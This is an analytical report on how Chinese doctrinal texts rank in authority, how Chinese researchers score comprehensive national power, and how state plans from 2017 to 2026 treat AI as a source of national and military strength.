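# AI in Chinese Strategic Doctrine and Calculations of National Power

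## Who writes Chinese military doctrine and how much authority each text has

Chinese strategic doctrine consists of the Party theory, military guidelines and teaching texts that the Chinese Communist Party uses to prepare its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for war. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become more prominent in it since 2017, when Party leader Xi Jinping told the PLA to adopt AI faster. Chinese officials and scholars count AI as part of comprehensive national power, their measure of a state's total strength relative to other states. PLA theorists also see AI as the basis of a coming form of war, "intelligentized warfare", in which AI and autonomous machines would supply most of a force's combat power.

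Foreign readers find these ideas in texts that vary widely in authority. A Party congress report binds every officer in the PLA, while a colonel's column in the army newspaper binds nobody, but either can be quoted abroad as what "China" believes.

### How the PLA makes doctrine

The PLA answers to the Party rather than to the state, so its doctrine begins with ideology. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, describes a hierarchy with three levels. The highest is the Party's military guiding theory, which gathers the military thought of Marx, Mao and each later leader down to Xi, and which each new leader adds to. The second is the military strategic guidelines, issued by the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the forces and that Xi chairs. The guidelines set out what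 threatens China, how the nature of war is changing and what kind of war the PLA should prepare to win. The third level is the operational concepts and regulations that tell units how to fight, which the CMC and the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's chief research institute, derive from the guidelines.

Every revision of the guidelines since Mao has kept the term "active defence", which means a strategy that is defensive in its overall aim but often offensive in particular campaigns and battles. The kind of war the guidelines cover has changed. Burke and colleagues list eight versions between 1956 and 2015, counting small revisions. The early ones concerned a great war against an invader. The 1985 version turned to limited "local wars", and the 2015 version to "informatized local wars", in which control of information decides the outcome. The manuals have lagged behind these changes,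 as the PLA issued its fourth generation of them in 1999, then developed a fifth that it never formally issued.

The CMC seems to have revised the guidelines again after the Party congress of October 2017. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow, a specialist at the US National Defense University, cites the postscript to a Chinese textbook as evidence. The CMC has not published the new guidelines, which have the most direct authority over how the PLA would use AI in war. Outsiders have to infer their contents from lower-ranking texts.

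The production of military theory is becoming more regulated. In January 2026 Xi signed an order issuing regulations on military theory work, which took effect on 1 March. The regulations cover long-term strategy, annual plans, and the registration and sharing of results, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026). *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, by the analyst K. Tristan Tang, adds that they include ways to measure what a theory contributes to combat effectiveness. Tang sees this as a sign that the leadership is dissatisfied with the theory it has been getting, a fair inference given years of repeated instructions to modernize theory. Tang also expects changes in operational doctrine to follow.

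### A ranking of the texts

The order below is a rough one. It depends on who issues a text and how many offices had to agree to it.

| Rank | Text | Who issues it | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party congress reports, Central Committee decisions, Xi's speeches | Party leadership | Direction and target dates |
| 2 | Military strategic guidelines, operations regulations | CMC | The strategy itself, where the text is public |
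| 3 | Five-year plans, defence white papers | State bodies, following the Party | Settled terms and priorities |
| 4 | *Science of Military Strategy*, *Science of Campaigns* | Academy of Military Sciences, National Defense University | What the PLA teaches its senior officers |
| 5 | *China Military Science*, theory pages of *PLA Daily* | Officers and researchers under their own names | Ideas under discussion |
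| 6 | Articles by civilian scholars, books by officers writing for themselves | Individuals | Opinion, sometimes well informed |

The Party's texts rank highest and come out first. The Central Committee approved its proposal for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and the national legislature took up the detailed state plan the following March. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the proposal, calls it "highly authoritative". Much of the wording in such documents carries over from one edition to the next, so specialists like Tang compare editions to find phrases that have been added or dropped. In War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), Peter Mattis concedes that white papers may be propaganda but advises using them for basic terms and policies, and never for the size or capability of the forces.

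The textbooks matter most for AI, because they are the highest-ranking public texts that discuss future war at length. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions of *Science of Military Strategy* in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The PLA's National Defense University, which trains commanders from senior colonel upwards, published its own in 1999 and 2015 and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. Wuthnow classes these books as teaching materials, not doctrine "per se". But a lieutenant general led the team that drafted the 2020 revision, and the team had probably read the secret guidelines, so what it chose to teach is indirect evidence of what the guidelines contain.

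Specialists disagree about which edition deserves most weight. Wuthnow (2021) recommended the 2020 revision as the standard reference. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, prefers the Academy's 2013 edition for the depth of its strategic thought and the standing of its contributors, and finds that the 2020 revision mostly repeats earlier thinking. But the 2013 edition appeared four years before Xi's congress report addressed intelligentization, so the edition Morris prefers is the least useful for studying AI.

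Signed articles are the easiest material to find and to misuse. *China military watch*, a column in an Australian think tank's publication, The Strategist, summarizes a typical one from *PLA Daily*, in which Tang Jiaming explains how to catch an enemy unprepared by completing the cycle of detection, judgement, decision and action faster than the enemy can. The article shows that an officer could argue this in the armed forces' official newspaper, and which vocabulary the editors found acceptable, but not that the CMC has adopted the idea, that any unit trains for it or that the necessary equipment exists. Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who theorize in print "are often speaking only for themselves". The best-known case is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book by two colonels that foreigners have often taken for official strategy.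 Mattis contrasts it with *Science of Military Strategy*, on which 35 Academy researchers worked in coordination with the relevant PLA departments.

Chinese journal articles on military AI come from both military and civilian institutions. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 of them and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from people at PLA institutions, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities; most of the rest gave no affiliation. Bresnick does not claim that any of them influence policy, since even the PLA's own researchers may not know about the newest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them.

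An idea gains weight when it appears in texts at more than one level. PLA analysts had written about intelligentization for years before it appeared in Xi's 2017 congress report and the 2019 defence white paper. The 2020 textbook then described it as a requirement for most of the services. These texts show that support for the idea extended beyond a few enthusiasts.

### Three stages and their dates

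Official texts divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means tanks, ships, aircraft and the other machinery of twentieth-century war. Informatization connects these with networks and sensors and adds precision weapons. Intelligentization gives AI and autonomous systems the leading role. The 2021 and 2026 five-year plans both call for the "integrated development" of all three, so the PLA does not have to finish one stage before it begins the next.

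Xi set three target dates for the PLA at the 2017 congress, and CGTN's *CPC sets three timed goals for national defense* gives the wording in English. By 2020 the PLA was to have "basically" achieved mechanization and come a long way in "IT application", the state broadcaster's term for informatization. By 2035 it is to have basically completed its modernization, and by mid-century it should be a "world-class force".

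The 2027 target is a later addition and marks the PLA's hundredth anniversary. Forecast International's *Analysis of China's 15th Five-Year Plan and Its Expected Impact* (2026) describes it as the plan's first major milestone. According to a Xinhua report carried by China Information News (2026), Xi told military delegates to the legislature on 7 March 2026 that the PLA must reach its centenary goal on schedule. In EUCLERA's English translation, the defence part of the plan has the centenary goals in its title and refers to a new "Three-Step" strategy, whose steps are now 2027, 2035 and mid-century. That part does not define what the PLA must be able to do by 2027.

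Such vagueness is normal. Wuthnow, in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, points out that "world-class" could mean having the best equipment, being able to beat the United States in a regional war, or being able to operate globally. Wuthnow suspects that nobody has yet set more precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan.

These texts call for the PLA to "accelerate" intelligentization, but none gives a date for completing it. The claim that China plans to have a fully AI-driven military by 2035 combines two statements that the official texts make separately. According to Bresnick, as of mid-2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately kept the definition of intelligentization vague.

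### Foreign armies and the word *anquan*

PLA authors often write about other armies when their real concern is their own. The habit goes back to 1991, when PLA strategists watched American forces defeat Iraq with networked precision strikes. According to Burke and colleagues, the strategists concluded that China was ill-prepared to face such an opponent in a conflict over Taiwan. In 1993 the PLA received new guidelines to prepare for local wars under "modern, high-tech conditions".

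Authors have a further reason to be indirect, since openly criticizing the PLA can hurt their careers. Bresnick therefore treated a recommendation that China develop some technology as evidence that the author thinks China lacks it. Such inferences can be wrong, because an article on the unreliability of American target-recognition software may hint at problems with Chinese software or may only reflect an interest in American weaknesses. The recommendations at the end, if there are any, are usually the best guide to which is meant.

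Translation causes a different problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against hostile people. The 2026 plan has a chapter on national security (*guojia anquan*), which covers infiltration, subversion and separatism, and another on public safety (*gonggong anquan*), the usual heading for accidents and disasters. These look like two subjects in English, but the Chinese terms share the same word.

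Translators render *rengong zhineng anquan* as either "AI safety" or "AI security", and the accompanying noun doesn't make clear which is meant. The phrase can cover a model that deceives its operators, a foreign spy who steals the model, or a chatbot that spreads politically forbidden content. The last is a serious concern because the plan puts political security, including the security of the Party's ideology, at the top of the national security agenda. Only a document's list of hazards shows which meaning its drafters intended.

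### What foreigners can still read

Nearly all public knowledge of Chinese military doctrine abroad comes from open sources, and Morris argues that these are becoming scarcer. *China Military Science*, one of the Academy's two leading journals, no longer appears to be publicly available. The PLA ended foreign access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago. The latest defence white paper dates from 2019. The only authoritative textbook on campaigns, *Science of Campaigns*, dates from 2006 and does not cover AI. In November 2020 the CMC issued trial guidelines on joint operations that might fill this gap, but it has not released the full text. In February 2025 the Chinese internet regulator published rules against circulating undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests and exercises. PLA contacts have also suggested to Morris that there will be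 no new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*.

On 1 April 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a portal that holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of China's scholarly publications, cut foreign users off from theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) attributed the move to an apparent directive from the security services. Most of this material was available again by April 2024, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, a notice from East View, the portal's foreign distributor. Journals, which research like Bresnick's depends on, were not cut off, though California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* mentions that CNKI had temporarily removed some articles for a copyright review. Bresnick took his snapshot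 of the database on 30 March 2023, two days before the cut-off.

Morris acknowledges that officials with security clearances have other material that fills some of the gaps. Without good texts, though, analysts tend to assume the PLA is like their own armed forces. Morris has been in war games where colleagues playing the Chinese side argued for drastic early escalation, even pre-emptive nuclear strikes on American targets, although the historical record and the PLA's books point to a more cautious approach.

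Wuthnow recommends checking what Chinese officials declare against what China builds and does. Satellite pictures soon showed that China had broken Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. This check works less well for AI, because a photograph can show a new drone on a runway but not whether its software waits for a human order before firing.

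## The index of comprehensive national power and how China scores itself against other states

Since the 1980s, Chinese researchers have tried to put a single number on comprehensive national power (CNP, *zonghe guoli*), although they can count a foreign country's machines far more easily than they can judge them. CNP covers everything a state can use to survive, develop and get its way abroad, from coal reserves to diplomatic standing. Shi (1999), in *新中国的综合国力* ("The Comprehensive National Power of New China"), counts potential strength as well as strength already in use. Official translators have rendered the term as "overall strength", "overall national strength" and "composite national strength", so readers of the English texts can easily miss that it is a fixed phrase.

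### From a defence study to the Party charter

The idea of comprehensive national power came out of defence planning. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, dropped Mao's line that world war was unavoidable. He argued that the forces restraining war were growing, and that a richer China would be one of them. Planners therefore needed a measure of strength that counted the economy and science as well as armies. Shi quotes Deng's instruction to look at a country's power comprehensively and from all sides.

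Huang Shuofeng, a PLA officer, began working on comprehensive national power (CNP) in 1984 as part of a study of China's defence strategy for the year 2000. The American analyst Michael Pillsbury interviewed him for a book published in 2000, and its chapter *Geopolitical Power Calculations*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the work began. Huang's group first tried foreign formulas. The best known was Ray Cline's, P = (C + E + M) × (S + W), which adds population and territory (C), economic power (E) and military power (M), then multiplies the sum by strategy (S) plus national will (W). Huang rejected it because it described a single moment, left the soft factors to the assessor's subjective judgement and had no term for science and technology, which CNP therefore included from the start.

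Wu Chunqiu, of the Academy of Military Sciences, followed in 1986 with an article on defence strategy and CNP. Quam (2025), in *PRC Conceptions of Comprehensive National Power*, traces the approach to systems engineering and to cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Huang built on models by Qian Xuesen, an engineer and expert in cybernetics. On this view a country's strengths depend on one another, and the government's job is to keep them in balance. Huang's cautionary case was the Soviet Union, where military competition brought on an economic crisis while innovation stalled and politics fell into turmoil. (Quam places Huang at the National Defense University and Pillsbury places him at the Academy of Military Sciences, but both are PLA institutions.)

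Party leaders adopted the term quickly. Jiang Zemin said in 1991 that international competition was ultimately a competition of CNP, and the Party wrote the term into its charter in 1992. Xi said in 2021 that gaining the advantage in this competition was the key to national rejuvenation. His report to the 2022 Party congress set the goal of leading the world in CNP and international influence by mid-century. The term therefore has the highest authority a Chinese text can confer, but none of the published formulas for calculating CNP has that authority.

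### Huang's four layers and seven elements

Huang's 2006 model has four layers. The top layer is CNP, the goal, which divides into hard power and soft power. Hard power consists of economic strength, science and technology, national defence and resources, and soft power consists of politics, culture and education, and foreign policy. More than 30 variables in the bottom layer feed these seven elements. The full calculation uses a main equation, 30 sub-equations and more than 150 indicators. AI is not one of the elements, so an assessor would have to enter its effects under science and technology, economic strength and national defence.

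An earlier version, from Huang's 1992 book, shows how the parts combine. In simplified form the equation is:

Y = K × Hᵃ × Sᵇ

In the formula Y = K × H^a × S^b, Y is national power, H the hard factors and S the soft ones. K is coordination, or how well the leadership organizes and directs the other factors. The exponents a and b depend on whether the country is developed or developing, and on whether it is at peace. Because the terms multiply, a gain in one adds more to Y when the others are high. In an invented example where both exponents are 0.5 and K is 1, raising H from 64 to 81 lifts Y from 48 to 54 if S is 36, but only from 32 to 36 if S is 16. Better technology would thus add less to the power of a badly governed state, and a fall in K would offset some of that gain.

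### The Academy of Social Sciences index of 1996

Civilian researchers produced the most transparent index. In 1996 a team led by Wang Songfen at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published scores for 18 countries in 1970, 1980 and 1990, along with the weights used to calculate them. The team collected 64 indicators, including cotton output, daily newspapers per thousand people and nuclear warheads. For each indicator, the leading country received 100 points. The leader was usually the country with the highest figure, or the one with the lowest where lower was better.

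The team first gave every indicator equal weight, which put Canada and Australia, with their rich land and few people, far above their real standing. A ranking that Quam reproduces, apparently from this unweighted stage, has Canada third in the world in 1990, ahead of Japan and Germany. So the team sorted the indicators into eight areas and weighted both the areas and the indicators within them, which dropped Canada to eighth. The weights add up to 1, and the table shows the points that each area contributed in 1990.

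| Area | Weight | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 0.28 | 24.3 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Science and technology | 0.15 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Foreign economic activity | 0.13 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Social development | 0.10 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Military capability | 0.10 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Natural resources | 0.08 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Government regulation and control | 0.08 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
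| Foreign affairs | 0.08 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| CNP (rounded separately) | 1.00 | 79.1 | 32.3 | 46.8 |

China came ninth. The two economic areas account for 27.4 points of its gap with the United States, and science for only 4.3. The science figure reflects the team's choice of measures, which were research spending as a share of GDP, the number of scientists and engineers, and the shares of machinery and high-technology goods in exports. Japan did best on these measures in 1990, and the United States earned only 59 per cent of the available points.

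An item's share of the total index is its weight within its category multiplied by the category's weight. Research spending as a share of GDP has 30 per cent of the science weight, so it counts for 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 of the total. Nuclear weapons have a quarter of the military weight, or 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, the same as arms exports. The team's 1994 survey on how well 18 governments regulated and controlled their countries, answered by 59 specialists at a Chinese economics conference, counts for 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048, nearly twice as much as nuclear weapons. The index has no entry for AI. However, its whole foreign affairs score, about a twelfth of the total, came from what Pillsbury's translation calls a "nerve network model", presumably an early neural network and so a distant ancestor of today's AI.

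### What AI would add to the 1996 score

AI would raise scores in several of these areas at once. As a hypothetical example, if it had raised China's 1990 scores by 20 points in science, 10 in economic activity and 10 in military capability, each on the 100-point scale, science would have added 20 × 0.15 = 3.0 points to China's total, the economy 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 and the military 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. The combined gain of 6.8 points would have closed about a seventh of the gap with the United States if other countries' scores had not changed. The CASS team raised the weight of science to 0.17 for its forecasts because it judged that science was becoming more important, and with that weight the gain would have been 7.2 points.

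These invented gains are generous. Twenty points would have taken China's science score from 30 to 50, most of the way to the American 59, and ten points would have raised its economic score by more than a third. A Chinese estimate implies a much smaller effect through the economy. According to Guangming Daily's *数字中国建设需要强大算力支撑* (2026) ("Building a Digital China Needs Strong Computing Power"), each 1 per cent of growth in computing power raises GDP by 0.0426 per cent on average, though the article names no source. China had 2,185 exaflops of computing power for AI at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), according to Zhou (2026), in Xinhua's *新闻多一点*, and plans to have 9,800 by 2030. If the ratio held and compounded over that expansion, GDP would be about 6.6 per cent higher. An equal rise in China's 1990 economic score would add half a point to its CNP,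 compared with 2.8 points in the illustration.

Because the leader on each item always scores 100, a country can lose points without getting any weaker. If the United States had 100 units of something and China had 40, and the United States then doubled its stock, China's score on that item would fall from 40 to 20. If both countries halved their stocks, neither score would change. This kind of measure cannot capture a benefit that two rivals share, such as a lower risk of accidents.

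### Where the method is weak

The CASS index is a weighted sum, which contradicts the theory behind comprehensive national power (CNP). Huang held that national power is non-linear, so small initial changes can produce very large ones later. In the CASS calculation, ten more points in science always add 1.5 to the total, however well or badly the government functions. Huang's equation, which multiplies its terms, fits the theory better, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the values of K and the exponents are estimates.

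The weights are judgements, and the choice of indicators matters just as much. Chinese researchers ranked their own country differently around 1990. Huang put it sixth in 1989, two researchers in Hubei put it seventh, and CASS put it ninth for 1990. Zhu, in *对我国国情国力的综合分析* ("A Comprehensive Analysis of China's National Conditions and Power"), a study from about the same time, ranked China sixth in CNP and seventieth in social development. Cheng (2014), in *基于主成分理想点法的综合国力评价模型*, an evaluation model funded by the national statistics research programme, used a statistical procedure to set the weights according to how much of the variation between countries each combination of indicators explained. The assessor no longer chooses the weights, but someone still has to choose the 25 indicators, and an indicator that varies a lot may not be important. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, acknowledges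 that weights are judgements by letting readers set their own for its eight measures of power in its *Weightings Calculator*.

It is also easier to count weapons than to judge their quality. In December 2009 CASS ranked China seventh of 11 countries in CNP but second in military power, ahead of Russia. The press report *中国综合国力排第七 军力排名仅次于美国* (2009) ("China Ranks Seventh in Comprehensive National Power, Military Second Only to the US") explains that large numbers of troops and weapons had raised the score. Its expert commentator, Li Shaojun, pointed out that the figures covered 7,580 Chinese tanks and 1,700 fighters regardless of quality, which Li thought almost impossible to assess.

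The forecasts also showed the method's limits. Huang and the CASS team nearly agreed on China's current power, which Huang put at 37 per cent of America's in 1989 and the CASS team at 41 per cent in 1990, but they disagreed about growth. Huang projected that Chinese power would grow by 5.8 per cent a year and American power by 2.7 per cent. Pillsbury extended those rates and found that the two countries would be level in 2021. The CASS team projected that China would gain less than 1 per cent a year and that Japan would almost catch the United States by 2010, but Japan stalled. Both teams stopped their published projections at 2010 or earlier, and people in Beijing told Pillsbury that going further might encourage foreign talk of a "China threat".

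According to Quam's *CNP Part III*, official assessments ranked China second in the world by the 2010s, only a few years after CASS had ranked it seventh. China's economy was growing fast, but a change in how national power was measured probably explains a good deal of the rise.

### The official score

No official model of CNP is public. The National Bureau of Statistics began a project to evaluate the CNP of major countries in 2013, using elements similar to Huang's, and its deputy director wanted the calculation to become a leading product of the research department. Quam infers from the bureau's later annual reports that it has made the official comparison ever since. The bureau gives only general assessments in public. In January 2023, its director announced that CNP had "reached a new level" and cited growth in GDP per head.

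Published debate about methods has declined since 2010, and Quam takes this as a sign that the state settled on a formula and kept it secret. That is possible, but scholars may have lost interest in a calculation that never gave stable answers. The Center for Strategic Translation, the American group that translated *China's Composite National Strength in 2049*, observes that most Chinese authors who use the term do not calculate anything and only mean the whole of a state's resources.

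### Yi Changliang's forecast for 2049

Yi Changliang heads the editorial board of a journal that belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministry-level body that coordinates economic policy. Yi's 2020 book forecasts comprehensive national power for 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Its formula adds economic strength, military strength, basic science and applied science to get hard power, then applies a risk factor that lowers the total if the country suffers internal turmoil. Yi multiplies the result by soft power, which rises with democratization, and by "smart power", meaning strategic competence.

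Yi gives China 43.08 points and the United States 200 in 2010, and forecasts 239.96 and 432.95 for 2049. China's score rises from 22 to 55 per cent of the American one, but the gap widens from 157 to 193 points. If both scores kept growing at their 2010–2049 rates, China would catch up in the early 2070s. The Party aims to lead the world by mid-century, so this forecast is surprisingly gloomy for someone so close to the planners.

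The pessimistic figures are based on the assumption that Chinese industry will go on imitating foreign technology. Yi meant them as a warning of what would happen without reform, and recommends, among other things, ending tenure for university professors so that they compete for their posts. The translators doubt that the calculations have much scientific validity and find the assumptions more interesting than the scores. The book includes AI among the technologies of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" that Yi wants Chinese scientists to pioneer.

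The assumption looks weaker in 2026 than in 2020. In June, the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po's *中國「六張網」系列｜AI算力需求強勁* (2026), an article on demand for computing power, placed DeepSeek and other Chinese models in the world's first rank. The evidence from research output is more mixed. The International Finance Forum (IFF), a Beijing-based organization that is compiling an index of AI competitiveness, searched journal databases up to February 2025 and found 768,643 AI papers from mainland China and 368,104 from the United States. China ranked only seventeenth for the papers' influence, a score that gave equal weight to average citations and the standing of the journals. The IFF also compared patents and found that American companies concentrated more on the foundations of AI, such as processor design and machine learning, where it thought China had a long way to go.

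### Computing power without a line of its own

No published Chinese CNP index appears to include AI, computing power or data as a separate indicator. The closest is a remark by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, on an inspection tour of computing centres in May 2026. iChongqing's *Chinese Vice Premier Calls for Accelerating National Integrated Computing Network* (2026) reports that Ding called computing power "an important indicator" of a nation's comprehensive strength, which in English suggests an item scored in an index. *CNP Part IV* (Quam, 2026) gives the original Chinese word as *tixian*, which means a manifestation or embodiment. Ding was stressing the importance of computing power, and his remark is not evidence that statisticians have added it to the formula.

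Less authoritative sources have made the same point. Wang (2026), a political scientist at Fudan University, argues in *以算力支撑新型国家能力体系建设* that computing power has become both a component and an important sign of state capacity. A September commentary from Chongqing is titled *算力也是国力*, "Computing Power Is Also National Power". State plans since 2017 have also treated AI as a source of power without specifying how much it should count.

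Chinese institutions that score AI do so in separate indexes. The five dimensions of the IFF's index are technology and its application, research, human capital, policy and regulation, and market acceptance with infrastructure. None concerns military use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has its own computing index. An early edition, the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, put the national total at 135 exaflops and compared it with other countries' totals. The count for AI alone was 782 exaflops in June 2025 and almost three times that a year later.

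Exaflops would be easy to add to a CNP formula, but they would raise the same problem as tank counts. Guangming Daily reports that China ranks second in the world in computing power, but the same article describes a glut of low-end capacity and a shortage of advanced chips. A total of operations per second does not distinguish low-end from advanced capacity or measure how well anyone uses the machines.

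### Scores, confidence and the risk of war

The effect of these scores on war depends on whether commanders believe them. Li Qingshan, a PLA colonel whom Pillsbury quotes, wrote that by analysing the CNP of the two sides "people can frequently know the results in advance". Li added that the balance shifts once fighting starts and that technology alone does not decide wars. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* treats CNP as the objective material basis for making strategy. Leaders who trusted an inflated score might therefore take a risk they would otherwise refuse. Quam worries in particular that Beijing will overestimate its ability to deter the United States from entering a conflict over Taiwan.

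Political pressure makes inflated scores more likely. Huang's scale for the soft elements starts at minus one, and a negative score for political strength would mean poor leadership or failing policies. No official statistician can comfortably report that about the Party. The same reluctance could affect any attempt to include AI's possible effects on social stability in the index.

By contrast, Huang's idea of balance implies that a state can spend too much on science. Quam argues that American export controls could push China into such overinvestment, a weakness that Washington could exploit, but warns that this could be destabilizing. Both effects depend on the scores guiding decisions, and Quam concedes there is little evidence that they do. Officials may cite CNP because it guides their choices, or because the phrase helps justify requests for money.

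## The national AI plan of 2017 and later state plans that treat AI as a source of power

China's planners have linked AI to comprehensive national power (CNP) since 2017, although no published CNP index has an entry for AI. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets national goals for AI up to 2030. DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy now based at Stanford University, published the whole text in English as *Full Translation* (2017).

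### Three target dates

The 2017 plan opens by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are building strategies around it to protect their security. It concludes that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and build a "first-mover advantage". The section on guiding ideology says AI should raise society's productive forces, comprehensive national power (CNP) and national competitiveness.

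The 2017 plan calls for AI to support science and technology, the economy, social development and national security, all of which count towards CNP in the 1996 index from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The plan also expects AI to strengthen the government. It says AI could detect changes in groups' thinking and psychology in good time and would play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. Huang Shuofeng's equation for national power has a term for how well the leadership coordinates a country's resources, and a planner who believed these claims would expect AI to raise that term too.

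Each target date comes with a goal for the technology, a value for the industry and a stage in the writing of rules.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
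| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The industrial targets imply that the core industry would grow by about 21 per cent a year for a decade. They are much easier to check than the technological targets, because the plan contains no test for "world-leading". The plan also has no separate military target, and its 2025 and 2030 goals list defence as one of several fields that will use AI.

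The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. It listed China's strengths as its data, its large demand for applications and its open market, and noted that the country ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents.

The 2017 plan is less specific about the dangers of AI. It says AI might change employment, violate privacy and cause problems in international relations, so its development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also calls for countries to study "robot alienation" together, a phrase that probably refers to machines slipping out of human control. The plan discusses these risks and military uses in separate passages and does not connect them.

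### Technology for civilian and military users

Only one paragraph in the plan's six groups of tasks is devoted to defence. It covers military-civilian integration, a policy of making civilian laboratories and companies useful to the armed forces and putting military research to civilian use. Research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry are to set up regular channels of communication. AI is to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and war-gaming (literally "military deduction"). The State Council encourages civilian researchers to join major defence projects and wants the two sides to share standards and research platforms. Defence laboratories are to pass their AI on to civilian users.

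The paragraph includes no budget, deadline, named weapon, or condition about human control. The phrase "the human is in the loop" appears elsewhere in the plan, in a list of basic theories for scientists to study. There it describes a way of combining human and machine intelligence and does not concern rules for weapons.

### Xi's two study sessions

The Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, meets about every six weeks to hear an expert lecture on a single subject. Xi speaks at these sessions, and lower officials learn what he wants from the official news report. Two of the sessions have been about AI.

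Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on the committee advising the government on the 2017 plan, gave the October 2018 lecture. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report, Xi called AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition in science and technology. He said AI was already influencing the structure of international politics and that China had to control the core technologies itself.

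That autumn, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the legislature's standing committee a similar message, calling AI "the new high ground in strategic competition" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). But Tan told the legislators that general AI, a system able to handle any kind of problem as people do, was still at its starting point, and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps.

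The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with its models. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), in CSET's translation, quotes Xi on what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI". *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), published in China Daily, the state newspaper for foreign readers, uses the milder "competitive edge" in what seems to be the same passage. Xi also spoke of a leap in China's "comprehensive AI strength", which applies the vocabulary of CNP to a single technology. He told officials to face the gaps with other countries and concentrate on high-end chips and basic software.

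Foreign specialists disagreed about what Xi meant by superiority. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short comments on the session, the researcher Kristy Loke concluded that China thinks it can win through adoption and sees no need to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that the official report did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, and that the invited lecturer specialised in computer vision. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. An omission from a short news report is weak evidence of a leader's intentions, and the Five-Year Plan has since supported Costigan's reading.

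Xi used stronger language on risk than before, saying that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calling for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, noted in the same forum that no Chinese leader had previously called the risks unprecedented. They also noted that Xi described no specific scenario, so it is unclear which sense of *anquan* he meant.

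### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 2017 plan mostly measured success by China's rank in the world. In August 2025 the State Council shifted attention to how many people and businesses use AI. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council did not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices, which makes it easier for local officials to report success.

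AI Plus ties AI to power mainly through the economy, by way of "revolutionary leaps for productive forces". Defence is not one of its six fields, though its governance section includes using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". The policy also has a strong international side, treating AI as an "international public good", offering help to poorer countries and encouraging universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects, whose code and models anyone can download.

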